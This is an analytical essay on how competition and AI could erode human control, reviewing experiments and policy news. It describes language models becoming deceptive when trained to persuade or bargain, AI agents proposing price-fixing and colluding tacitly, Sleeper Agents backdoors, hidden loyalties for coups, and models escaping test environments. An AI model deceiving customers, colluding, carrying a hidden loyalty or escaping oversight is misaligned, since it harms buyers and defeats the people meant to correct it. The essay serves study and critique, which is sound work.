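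Only part of this is in the model, which tracks people's capacity to question and change what AI recommends:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if unused)

D is the share of decisions that officials leave to AI. If they leave half of their decisions to AI and stay in practice, capacity falls by 4% a year. D rises as crises get more attention and as capacity falls, and a higher D then lowers capacity further. With these rates, Sahoo finds that the decline becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. With other rates, it takes between 8 and 50 years.

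But the number in brackets can never be more than 1, so capacity can fall or stand still but never grow. The model doesn't allow for hiring or training experts. Sahoo concludes that the result is robust because every set of rates leads to an irreversible loss, but the equation guarantees the decline. The model also takes the attention to crises as given and includes no rival governments and no term for values. The claims about attention and outdated values are therefore assertions, though not implausible ones.

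Sahoo's evidence is that US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and didn't recover when the economy did. Sahoo says this was a fall from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The percentages can't be right, because the government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007. Even if the dollar figures are sound, they show that governments neglect prevention even without AI, not that AI will make the neglect permanent.

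### When competition serves people

Competition also gives people cheap food and safer cars, but it works in customers' favour only when they can judge what they are buying. If customers could see which insurer reviewed its decisions, and cared, an insurer that was the only one to drop review might earn 8 instead of 13, while its rival earned 12. Keeping review would then be the better choice whatever the other insurer did. In practice, most people rarely make a claim and couldn't tell good review from bad. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food, which does slow damage in amounts too small to notice in a meal. Shoppers can't punish the seller, so regulators test the food.

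Buyers' good judgement isn't enough if the harm falls on someone else. When Hammer Co. replaces its workers, they lose the power to strike, and society may lose a little of its influence over employers and the state. Customers can tell whether a hammer is good, but these losses don't affect the hammer's quality. Liability can make an insurer pay for a wrongly refused claim, but it is hard to imagine anyone suing over a small loss of collective bargaining power. Buyers' judgement and liability are therefore weak protections against the harms that matter most to the argument about disempowerment, and much depends on rules.

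Rules have to bind every serious rival, or the companies that obey them lose business to those that don't. A government can apply rules to every company in its own country, although Fudenberg and Koh note that critics fear intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. No one can enforce a rule between countries, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even responsible rivals are likely to disagree about what is safe. Countries might still keep some bargains without outside enforcement, because each side would lose something by breaking them. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact of this kind, in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

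### What the theory predicts

If competition is the main reason companies give up human control, companies with many rivals should drop human review sooner than monopolies that use the same AI. The gap should be widest where customers can't tell whether work has been reviewed. Companies that are falling behind should drop review first, and others should follow quickly. Voluntary pledges should fail where cheating is profitable and hard to detect, while strict liability should preserve review across an industry. If Critch is right about the order of automation, countries that start by automating different jobs should end up with similar levels of automation.

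If short horizons, rather than competition, lead companies to cut review and training, we would expect managers with quarterly targets to make these cuts even where they have no rivals, and sooner than managers of family-owned companies in the same business. We would also expect students to start avoiding occupations exposed to AI before the jobs disappear.

Staffing figures alone can't confirm any of this, because a company may also drop review when its AI has become so accurate that reviewers find nothing to correct. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how many harmful mistakes reviewers were still catching when the company let them go.

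## What companies, governments and AI agents do under competition

Little data exists on which companies drop human review first, so the evidence on premise 3 comes from experiments in which AI models compete, markets where software sets prices, and the recent actions of AI companies and governments.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over customers, voters and readers, and checked whether the models became less truthful. (In a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander, the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.)

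The study used two small, freely available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. It wrote two competing versions of each message, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different backgrounds, who each chose the version they preferred. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate its own winning messages. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the simulated people's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o compared their messages with the original material and flagged false or misleading claims.

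The table gives the results of training with text feedback. A model that gained nothing from training would win 50% of contests against its untrained version.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
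| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan as 80 when the article reported at least 78. Campaign statements also became more populist. El and Zou count this as misalignment, which is debatable because a candidate who attacks the other side may be representing voters accurately.

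The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure is actually based on a 56.3% win rate in contests between pitches. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%. The two figures also come from different training methods.

One result doesn't fit the idea of a bargain in which a model becomes less truthful but more successful. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15, yet it won only 50.1% of contests, which is almost no gain. El and Zou compare trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change may come from retraining a small model on its own writing, regardless of which messages won.

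The results also depended on how the simulated audience was described. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by life story, misleading pitches and populism still increased, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. But false claims in election messages didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

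El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result, but the comparison tests only whether the pitch is persuasive. A real customer who finds that the case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review. The experiment is decent evidence that rewarding persuasion can make small models somewhat less truthful, but we can infer little from it about how much less truthful they would become in a market where lies have consequences.

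OpenAI's rules also limit some training of its models. When El and Zou tried to train one on election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable block on training for sales or for attention on social media.

### Agents that do business with one another

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) later tested the same idea in negotiation. It trained models to get the best deal, with no reward for lying, and they became more deceptive as they got better at bargaining. Their language stayed bland, but they made deceptive offers that went beyond the point at which the other side should have walked away. When two trained agents bargained with each other, they did worse overall.

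Lying isn't always an advantage, though. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against each other for contracts. They lied more when explicitly permitted to deceive, but the most successful group won 66% of the time with that permission and 80% when the instructions didn't mention deception.

The most natural setting so far is Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run rival vending-machine businesses for a year. The agents are instructed to operate profitably, but are neither encouraged nor forbidden to be dishonest. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents built on 13 leading models. It classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to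 Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and many of these look like carelessness. Agents made 137 false statements about whether they had made a payment, and they could have checked the bank record each time. The written reasoning available for the misaligned emails confirmed a bad intention in only 15% of cases, although Li and colleagues could read only summaries of it.

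If competitive pressure caused the dishonesty, there should be more of it when business is bad. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when an agent was running out of stock. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. The clearest association was with rivals' conduct. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. That fits the idea that bad conduct spreads between competitors, but misaligned emails also became rarer over the year, which we wouldn't expect in a race to the bottom. More capable models were no worse than weaker ones.

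AI sellers can also undercut one another until they go bankrupt. This often happened in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), where five AI-run firms sold the same product to customers who bought from the cheapest firm they could see, although training aimed at stable pricing helped. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that auctions between AI agents settled at the competitive price less reliably than auctions between people.

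Enforcement seems to change what AI agents do. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), agents on a simulated shopping platform exploited weaknesses in its reputation system without being told to. Outside penalties changed how the agents reasoned, and still worked when money was short. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) also focuses on penalties that a marketplace operator can impose, because earlier studies had mostly diagnosed dishonesty or tried to train it out of the models. These are simulations, but they support the point that liability, unlike a promise, can change the payoffs.

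### High prices without an agreement

Rival shops that all charge high prices may be colluding, or they may just be bad at setting prices. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers never communicate but keep prices high because each expects the others to punish a price cut.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four sellers, each with a cost of 1.00 per item. If each sets its best price given the others' prices, they all charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each. If they acted as a single monopoly, they would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the rest stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 and leaves the others with 0.08 each. The sellers face the same dilemma as the insurers, except that customers gain when the sellers fail to cooperate.

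*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reported the first influential experiment, before language models were in wide use. Simple programs learned by trial and error which prices were most profitable, and came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. To test for collusion, the researchers examined what happened after one program cut its price. Its rival cut its own price for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Economists expect a cartel to punish price cuts temporarily in this way.

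Lee recounts critics' other explanations for the high prices. Programs can get stuck at high prices because they stop experimenting too early, and programs that also learn from the prices they didn't charge can end up competing normally. The programs also needed long training, so it was doubtful that a real business would use them.

Language models can raise prices together without being trained or told to do so. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of collusion. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, profits came close to a monopoly's. When they mentioned selling more by undercutting the rival, prices were lower but still above the competitive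 level. A 2026 revision found that the results hold for the much newer GPT-5.2.

To find the cause, Fish and colleagues rewound the experiment to an earlier round, replaced the model's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the model's explanations because it shows that changing the plan changes the prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars, so concern about them probably explains only part of the result. Fish and colleagues also point out that a shopkeeper might know little about this behavior. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude, it said no.

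Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested for collusion by varying how much the sellers cared about the future. Sellers that ignore the future have no reason to fear later punishment for cutting prices, so they should not collude. Two short-sighted agents did charge the competitive price, while two patient ones charged 22% more. The increase was 10% when only one agent was patient, and 7% when one had less information about its rival's prices. Collusion also became harder to sustain with more sellers. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

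Real markets are mixed in this way, which is reassuring, but Lee's results are less reassuring. Lee put the cheapest models from four companies into markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. So four sellers aren't always enough to prevent high prices. Sellers using GPT captured none of the extra profit, but only because they charged more than a monopoly would and drove customers away. Judged by prices alone, this might have looked like the strongest collusion.

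Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion either. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive, because Gemini started with the highest price and the others priced just below it. Only markets with one model from each company were clearly less collusive than the average market where all sellers used the same model.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) had no direct data on which stations used the software, so it inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. This argues against the innocent explanation that the software was better at judging demand, since that should have helped stations without rivals too. Where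 two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. A Marketing Science Institute summary of a talk by one of the researchers puts the increase at 30% (MSI, 2024).

Stations might also have adopted the software because their local market was changing. Assad and colleagues addressed this by using adoption decisions made at the brands' headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at a particular station. But they inferred adoption from prices and couldn't observe what the software was doing, so the study shows that competition weakened but doesn't prove exactly how.

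Collusion is a failure to compete, so these studies don't show that competition forces companies to act this way. A German station that adopted the software before its rivals didn't even earn a higher margin, although it may have sold more petrol. The studies do show a small, measurable case of social misalignment without a technical failure. Each owner gives the software a lawful instruction and the software follows it, yet customers end up paying more without any manager having decided that they should.

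Rules also seem able to reduce collusion between AI sellers. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI* (2026), an outside system of enforcement reduced it, while telling the sellers not to collude did not. Keppo and colleagues found that one model did respond to such instructions, so prompts may help in some settings. But a company that profits from high prices has little reason to tell its AI not to collude.

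### Anthropic's promise to pause

The record of AI companies is harder to interpret than an experiment, because we can't observe what the companies would have done without rivals. The most discussed case is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

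In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. First, the company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous. Second, politics had shifted away from safety and towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later levels were very hard for one company to achieve alone. For example, Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

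Only part of this is about rivals, but company representatives spoke more bluntly about competition elsewhere. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told *Business Insider* that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

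A company without rivals would have faced the same unclear thresholds and technical difficulties, but it could have waited until it had solved them. Competition is therefore a good explanation of why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, though not of why the safeguards were late. The promise failed much as the theory predicts for a pledge that carries no penalty for breaking it. However, Anthropic changed it openly, and did so before reaching the levels where it expected the rules to become unworkable.

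The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to report publicly on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases. The company presents its goals for improving safety as targets rather than binding commitments.

Anthropic had also hoped that its original policy would start a "race to the top", and to some extent it did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU have since begun to require such documents. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so this is weak evidence that competitors would copy more demanding safety measures.

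Other companies' safety commitments can also depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 says the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

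These clauses resemble the insurer's decision to drop review once its rival has done so. They also have a more respectable justification, which is that withholding dangerous help prevents less harm if anybody can already get the same help from a rival's model. That argument would apply even if the company had no sales to lose. In practice the two motives are hard to tell apart, because both lead a company to do the same thing at the same time.

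Critics of Anthropic reject the idea that competition forced it to act as it did. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that it had at least 80 prominent signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The signatories object that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and accuse the company of trying to amass power. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* adds that the company's filing for investors presents as a possible competitive advantage a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next.

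On this view, Anthropic helps set the pace rather than reluctantly following it. Both accounts could be true. A company may believe that powerful AI is coming anyway, that it should be among the leaders, and that leading requires speed. Its own ambition and convictions then keep it in the race, while rivals push it to go faster. Premise 3 describes the pressure from rivals but leaves out the company's own ambition and convictions.

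Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon wrote that both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

But both companies have slowed down at times. They paused some safety tests that summer after their models broke out of test environments and reached real computer systems. OpenAI later paused training of its most advanced models, a spokesperson said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Anthropic has also been in a legal battle with the White House, which wanted it to remove some restrictions on military use of its models. A company that always gave way to commercial pressure would be unlikely to refuse so large a customer. These episodes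 count against the strong version of premise 3, in which no company can hold back. They are weaker evidence against the moderate version, because the pauses followed alarming and embarrassing incidents, and a company may find a pause of this kind much easier than an open-ended one.

### Delay, opposition and lobbying

The EU's AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, pointing out that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It also presented the amendment as part of a plan to make European business more competitive.

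The first reason is genuine, because companies struggle to comply with a law when nobody has written down what compliance involves. But a government less worried about falling behind could have issued temporary guidance instead. Competition probably explains a good part of the delay, and administrative trouble the rest. The postponement also has an end date, so the government hasn't yet given up control.

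The Los Angeles Times reports that President Donald Trump has described talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China. In November 2026, according to *Bloomberg*, Trump told foreign leaders that the US opposes "any form of robust regulation". Ideology seems to be the main cause of this opposition, with competition as an additional argument that persuades people who don't share the ideology. In January 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, and that order also applied to industries that weren't in a race with China. If China stopped developing AI tomorrow, his administration would probably still oppose most regulation of it.

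Lobbying can help test companies' motives, because a company that cuts corners only because its rivals do should welcome a law that binds them all. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for rules and for independent testing before release, and Anthropic says it has wanted regulation for years. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards. By then, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, had put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws. Competition alone can't explain why companies in the same race have backed opposite policies.

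Public support for rules can also be self-serving. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press for the Los Angeles Times article thought that the companies wanted to shape the rules and appeal to investors before selling shares. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight, according to Mint. A company may seek changes to a bill because it thinks the bill is badly drafted, or because it wants a rule that costs its rivals more than itself. One can't tell which motive applies to Anthropic without knowing which clauses it tried to change.

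### Where companies and governments chose restraint

The same EU amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced. So Europe's lawmakers were willing to ban an AI product outright even while they worried about competitiveness. It helped that the victims are easy to identify, the harm is obvious and no country expects to become rich or secure by making such apps. The ban shows that democracies can still act quickly against AI, but not that they would act against a technology that gave their rivals an advantage.

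Tech Policy Press reported that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. If the states win large damages, every company that sells chatbots in those states will find it cheaper to make them safe than to neglect safety. The courts haven't decided yet, and the suits concern injuries to particular people, not a slow loss of human influence.

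In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, a promise that goes directly against premise 3. THE Journal reported that the models would have to accept being shut down, and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

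Microsoft has a commercial reason to take the code seriously. It sells mainly to companies and governments, which don't want an AI agent deleting files or breaking the law on their behalf. Competition may favour control over agents where customers can see its value. But that kind of control protects the customer who gives the orders. An employer could replace its whole staff with perfectly obedient Microsoft agents, and the code would not stop it.

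The broadest attempt at joint restraint is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes a meeting of about 50 participants, including heads of state and government and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Developers that signed promised to disclose the known risks of their advanced models, let qualified outsiders test them and build in ways to interrupt them. Signatories also agreed to share warnings about serious incidents and publish non-sensitive test results. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

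Promising to share information about failures is a real step for companies in a close race, because the information helps rivals as well as the public. The testing, if it happens, will also make it harder for each company to cut corners unnoticed. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the official summary has no timetable or penalties. The Next Web counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories, which did not include the US, China, Google or Meta. A company that found its promises burdensome could therefore point to powerful rivals that had never made them.

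The Call also deals mainly with shared dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and AI systems that escape control. None of the reported commitments limits how many decisions a company or government may hand over to AI, or requires it to keep people in any particular job.

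## Rule by a few people and loss of control by everyone

Suppose a country hands its tax office to AI. The president might then order an audit of every opposition donor, and the system would carry it out, with no clerk left to refuse. Or the country might end up with a system that no president can redirect, because nobody understands how it sets assessments and revenue collapses whenever a minister interferes. Each new president would then sign whatever it recommends.

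In power concentration, control over the economy or the state passes to a small group of people, as with the obedient tax office. The tax office that nobody can redirect illustrates a general loss of control, in which no person or group is in control. An ordinary citizen is about equally powerless in both cases, which may be why people often confuse the two.

Power concentration benefits the people who gain power, so they have a reason to bring it about and to hide the attempt. It also doesn't require AI to malfunction. *Extreme power concentration* treats it as the problem that remains if developers solve technical alignment, because AI that reliably obeys its operators gives them immense power once they no longer need other people. A general loss of control harms everyone, including presidents and billionaires. The people best placed to stop it would therefore want to, if they saw it coming,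 which makes it harder to explain how a loss of control could happen.

The warning signs differ too. A leader preparing to seize power might replace officials who can refuse orders, or dismiss the inspectors who check whom the government's AI obeys. A general loss of control would have less dramatic signs, such as elections that change the government but not the policies, even where every candidate promised to change them. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that he expects competitive pressure to force whichever party wins to disempower the population, and that he doesn't especially fear one party taking over for good.

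Remedies for one problem can make the other worse. A president who can override any government AI protects the country from a system that nobody controls, but a would-be dictator needs that same power. AI that refuses unlawful orders makes a coup harder, but it may also refuse people trying to correct its mistakes. Letting a large majority of the legislature override the system would reduce both dangers if legislators understood what they were voting on.

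Speed doesn't reliably distinguish rule by a few people from loss of control by everyone. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* points out that a deliberate power grab can take years of slow erosion, while a race that nobody planned could disempower most people quickly. In a comment on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), David Manheim objects that writers on disempowerment rarely define the control that people are supposed to lose. That control is already partial, since a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably make a company switch off a data centre. A general loss of control would therefore mean that people could no longer steer even through legislatures, courts and boards, not just that most citizens couldn't get their way.

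### Coups with few supporters

Seizing control of a state usually requires many people to cooperate. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, legislators got into the parliament building and voted to lift it within hours. The Constitutional Court later attributed the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

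In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- **A workforce that obeys a few people.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the leader's orders. The leader then no longer has to persuade thousands of people to take part in a coup, or worry that they will refuse.
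- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve them secretly. It behaves normally in tests, and the army or the government adopts it. If AI systems also build their successors, they can pass the loyalty on, so one act of tampering could affect many later systems.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design. They use it to gain power until a coup becomes possible, while their rivals have nothing comparable to defend themselves with.

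Replacing human workers with AI mainly helps people who already hold office, since they can lawfully order it. Hidden loyalties in AI systems could let an executive or engineer take over a state in which they hold no office.

Some evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. But a fixed response to a date is far simpler than a loyalty that would have to guide a model's actions throughout a coup, and the researchers knew what behaviour they had trained into the models.

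Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, giving several institutions access to the best systems, and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier, so that a plotter would have to corrupt several companies. These measures do much less against an elected leader who openly orders that AI replace human staff, so the three also want rules on how governments may use AI, which are easier to pass before a leader has a reason to break them.

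### How rule by a few could become rule by nobody

A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI loses the people who could have restrained it. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotters have to trust the AI with the takeover, and they can't easily use other people to watch it. An attempted coup could therefore end with no human in charge.

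A ruler whose AI works well could also lose control later. For most of almost 700 years, Japan's emperors reigned while shoguns, the country's military rulers, governed. The emperors kept their titles and ceremonies, but had little practice in governing and few people who answered only to them. A dictator who left every decision to AI might end up in the same position, and the dictator's heirs even more so. In Japan, the shoguns held the power that the emperors had lost, but if an AI system governed instead, perhaps no person would hold it.

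Rose Hadshar described three worries in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025: deliberate power grabs, changes in who has wealth, and people becoming less able to understand events and react to them. Hadshar thinks extreme concentration of power would most likely involve all three. Power is easier to take from people who can't tell what is happening, and a small group that has become very rich is better able to take it. Changes in wealth and the loss of people's ability to understand and react can happen without anyone planning them, so they could also weaken the small group itself.

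### How concentrated AI is

Chip supply is the most concentrated part of the industry. Nvidia sells most AI chips. Google and Amazon design their own, but all three rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

Computing power has also shifted to private companies. In a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers from the research group Epoch AI, companies' share of computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments and universities held most of the rest, and about three quarters of the total was in the US. These shares are approximate because the dataset covers a minority of the world's AI computing. Capital is concentrated as well. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025,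 much of it on data centres.

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest models. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. US regulators call a market highly concentrated when the squares of all companies' percentage shares add up to more than 1,800. These three companies alone bring the total to 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770.

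But a concentrated market isn't necessarily a natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. AI has one feature of a natural monopoly, since training a model costs a lot and serving another customer costs little. Yet the leader keeps changing. By Menlo's estimate, OpenAI had 50% of the same market in 2023 and Anthropic had 12%. Rivals also catch up quickly because researchers change jobs, publish ideas and train models on the output of other models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come mostly from China and trail the leaders by months.

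A lag of months matters more if progress speeds up. If capability, on some scale, doubles every six months, a rival that is six months behind has half the leader's capability. If AI automates research and capability doubles every month, the same six-month lag leaves the rival with 1/64 of the leader's capability. Open-weight models help only people who have the chips to run them. Today's competition is therefore good evidence that no company has a lasting lead now, but weaker evidence that none could get one.

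The risk of a coup depends more on who supplies AI to the army and the government than on who has the largest share of the AI market. A company with 90% of the market would still be subject to courts and police, but a defence ministry that bought all its AI from a company with 10% could be in serious danger if that AI had a hidden loyalty.

### How weakness spreads between systems

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, everyone can lose control without a coup, because people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture together. As wages become less important, AI companies and their owners grow rich and spend some of their wealth on lobbying. The resulting laws protect that wealth and make it easier to replace more people with AI. Money and government both influence what people read and watch, so the public comes to favour the change, or at least see it as normal.

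Today people often use one of these systems to correct another. American tobacco companies spent decades funding lobbyists and research that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. But doctors published the evidence, state governments sued, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to about 11% in the early 2020s. The correction was slow and relied on scientists, lawyers and officials whose income didn't depend on tobacco. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would weaken all the systems at once, leaving none strong enough to correct the others.

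Whether weakness that spreads in this way leads to a total loss depends on how strongly the systems affect one another. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, each point lost there costs them half a point over the state, and each point lost over the state costs another half a point over the economy. Each round is then a quarter the size of the one before, and the total loss over the economy is

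10 + 2.5 + 0.625 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 13 points

If each lost point causes a loss of 0.9 of a point instead, the total is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 53 points. If it causes a loss of more than one point, the losses grow until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured these numbers for real societies.

Davidson has asked why the three systems wouldn't reinforce one another's alignment, given that they start out fairly well aligned. The question is reasonable, because by the same arithmetic a gain in human influence would spread just as a loss does. A continuing decline therefore needs a continuing cause, which Kulveit and colleagues identify as institutions' shrinking need for people. Davidson grants that economic competition could also make a culture favour handing decisions to AI, but thinks the argument is then about competitive pressure to rely on misaligned AI.

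### Landowners and kings

Duvenaud doubts that the owners of the machines would stay in charge even if most other people lost their influence. Like Millidge, he points to the landed aristocracy. England's aristocrats had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, he told Wiblin, so they could see the new economy coming, but they mostly missed out on it. Kings also lost their absolute power and became figureheads with a small allowance.

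The history supports this argument less than it seems to. Many landowners profited from the coal under their estates or the cities that spread across them. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that until about 1880, a century after industrialisation began, more than half of Britain's very richest men were still landowners. Kings lost power partly by force. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688, which gave later monarchs good reason to give way. The comparison is decent evidence that owners can lose control of an economy they don't understand. But other people gained the power that aristocrats and kings lost, so it doesn't show that everyone can lose control.

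Duvenaud acknowledged to Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep a small share of the machine economy's income for ever. He expects life to be comfortable for a long time and to become dangerous once the economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce. As a made-up example, if the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of it falls from 100% to 1%, they are ten times as rich. But if machines bid up the price of land fiftyfold, people can afford only a fifth as much of it. People's relative disempowerment could thus become absolute without anyone's income falling.

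### Would anyone keep the gains?

When Kulveit and colleagues released their paper, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger accepted much of it but thought it described power concentration rather than a loss of control by everyone. Roger expects three conditions to hold while AI replaces human workers:

- **AI systems mostly tell the truth.** If developers want to, they can prevent blatant lying and tampering with measurements. Roger is unsure about this, and puts the chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against them at perhaps 20%.
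- **AI systems don't get strong rights of their own.** AI may run companies, but people own the profits, at least until they are confident that AI shares human values.
- **There is no all-consuming world war.** No conflict arises in which people think it worth risking humanity's destruction or using up all its resources.

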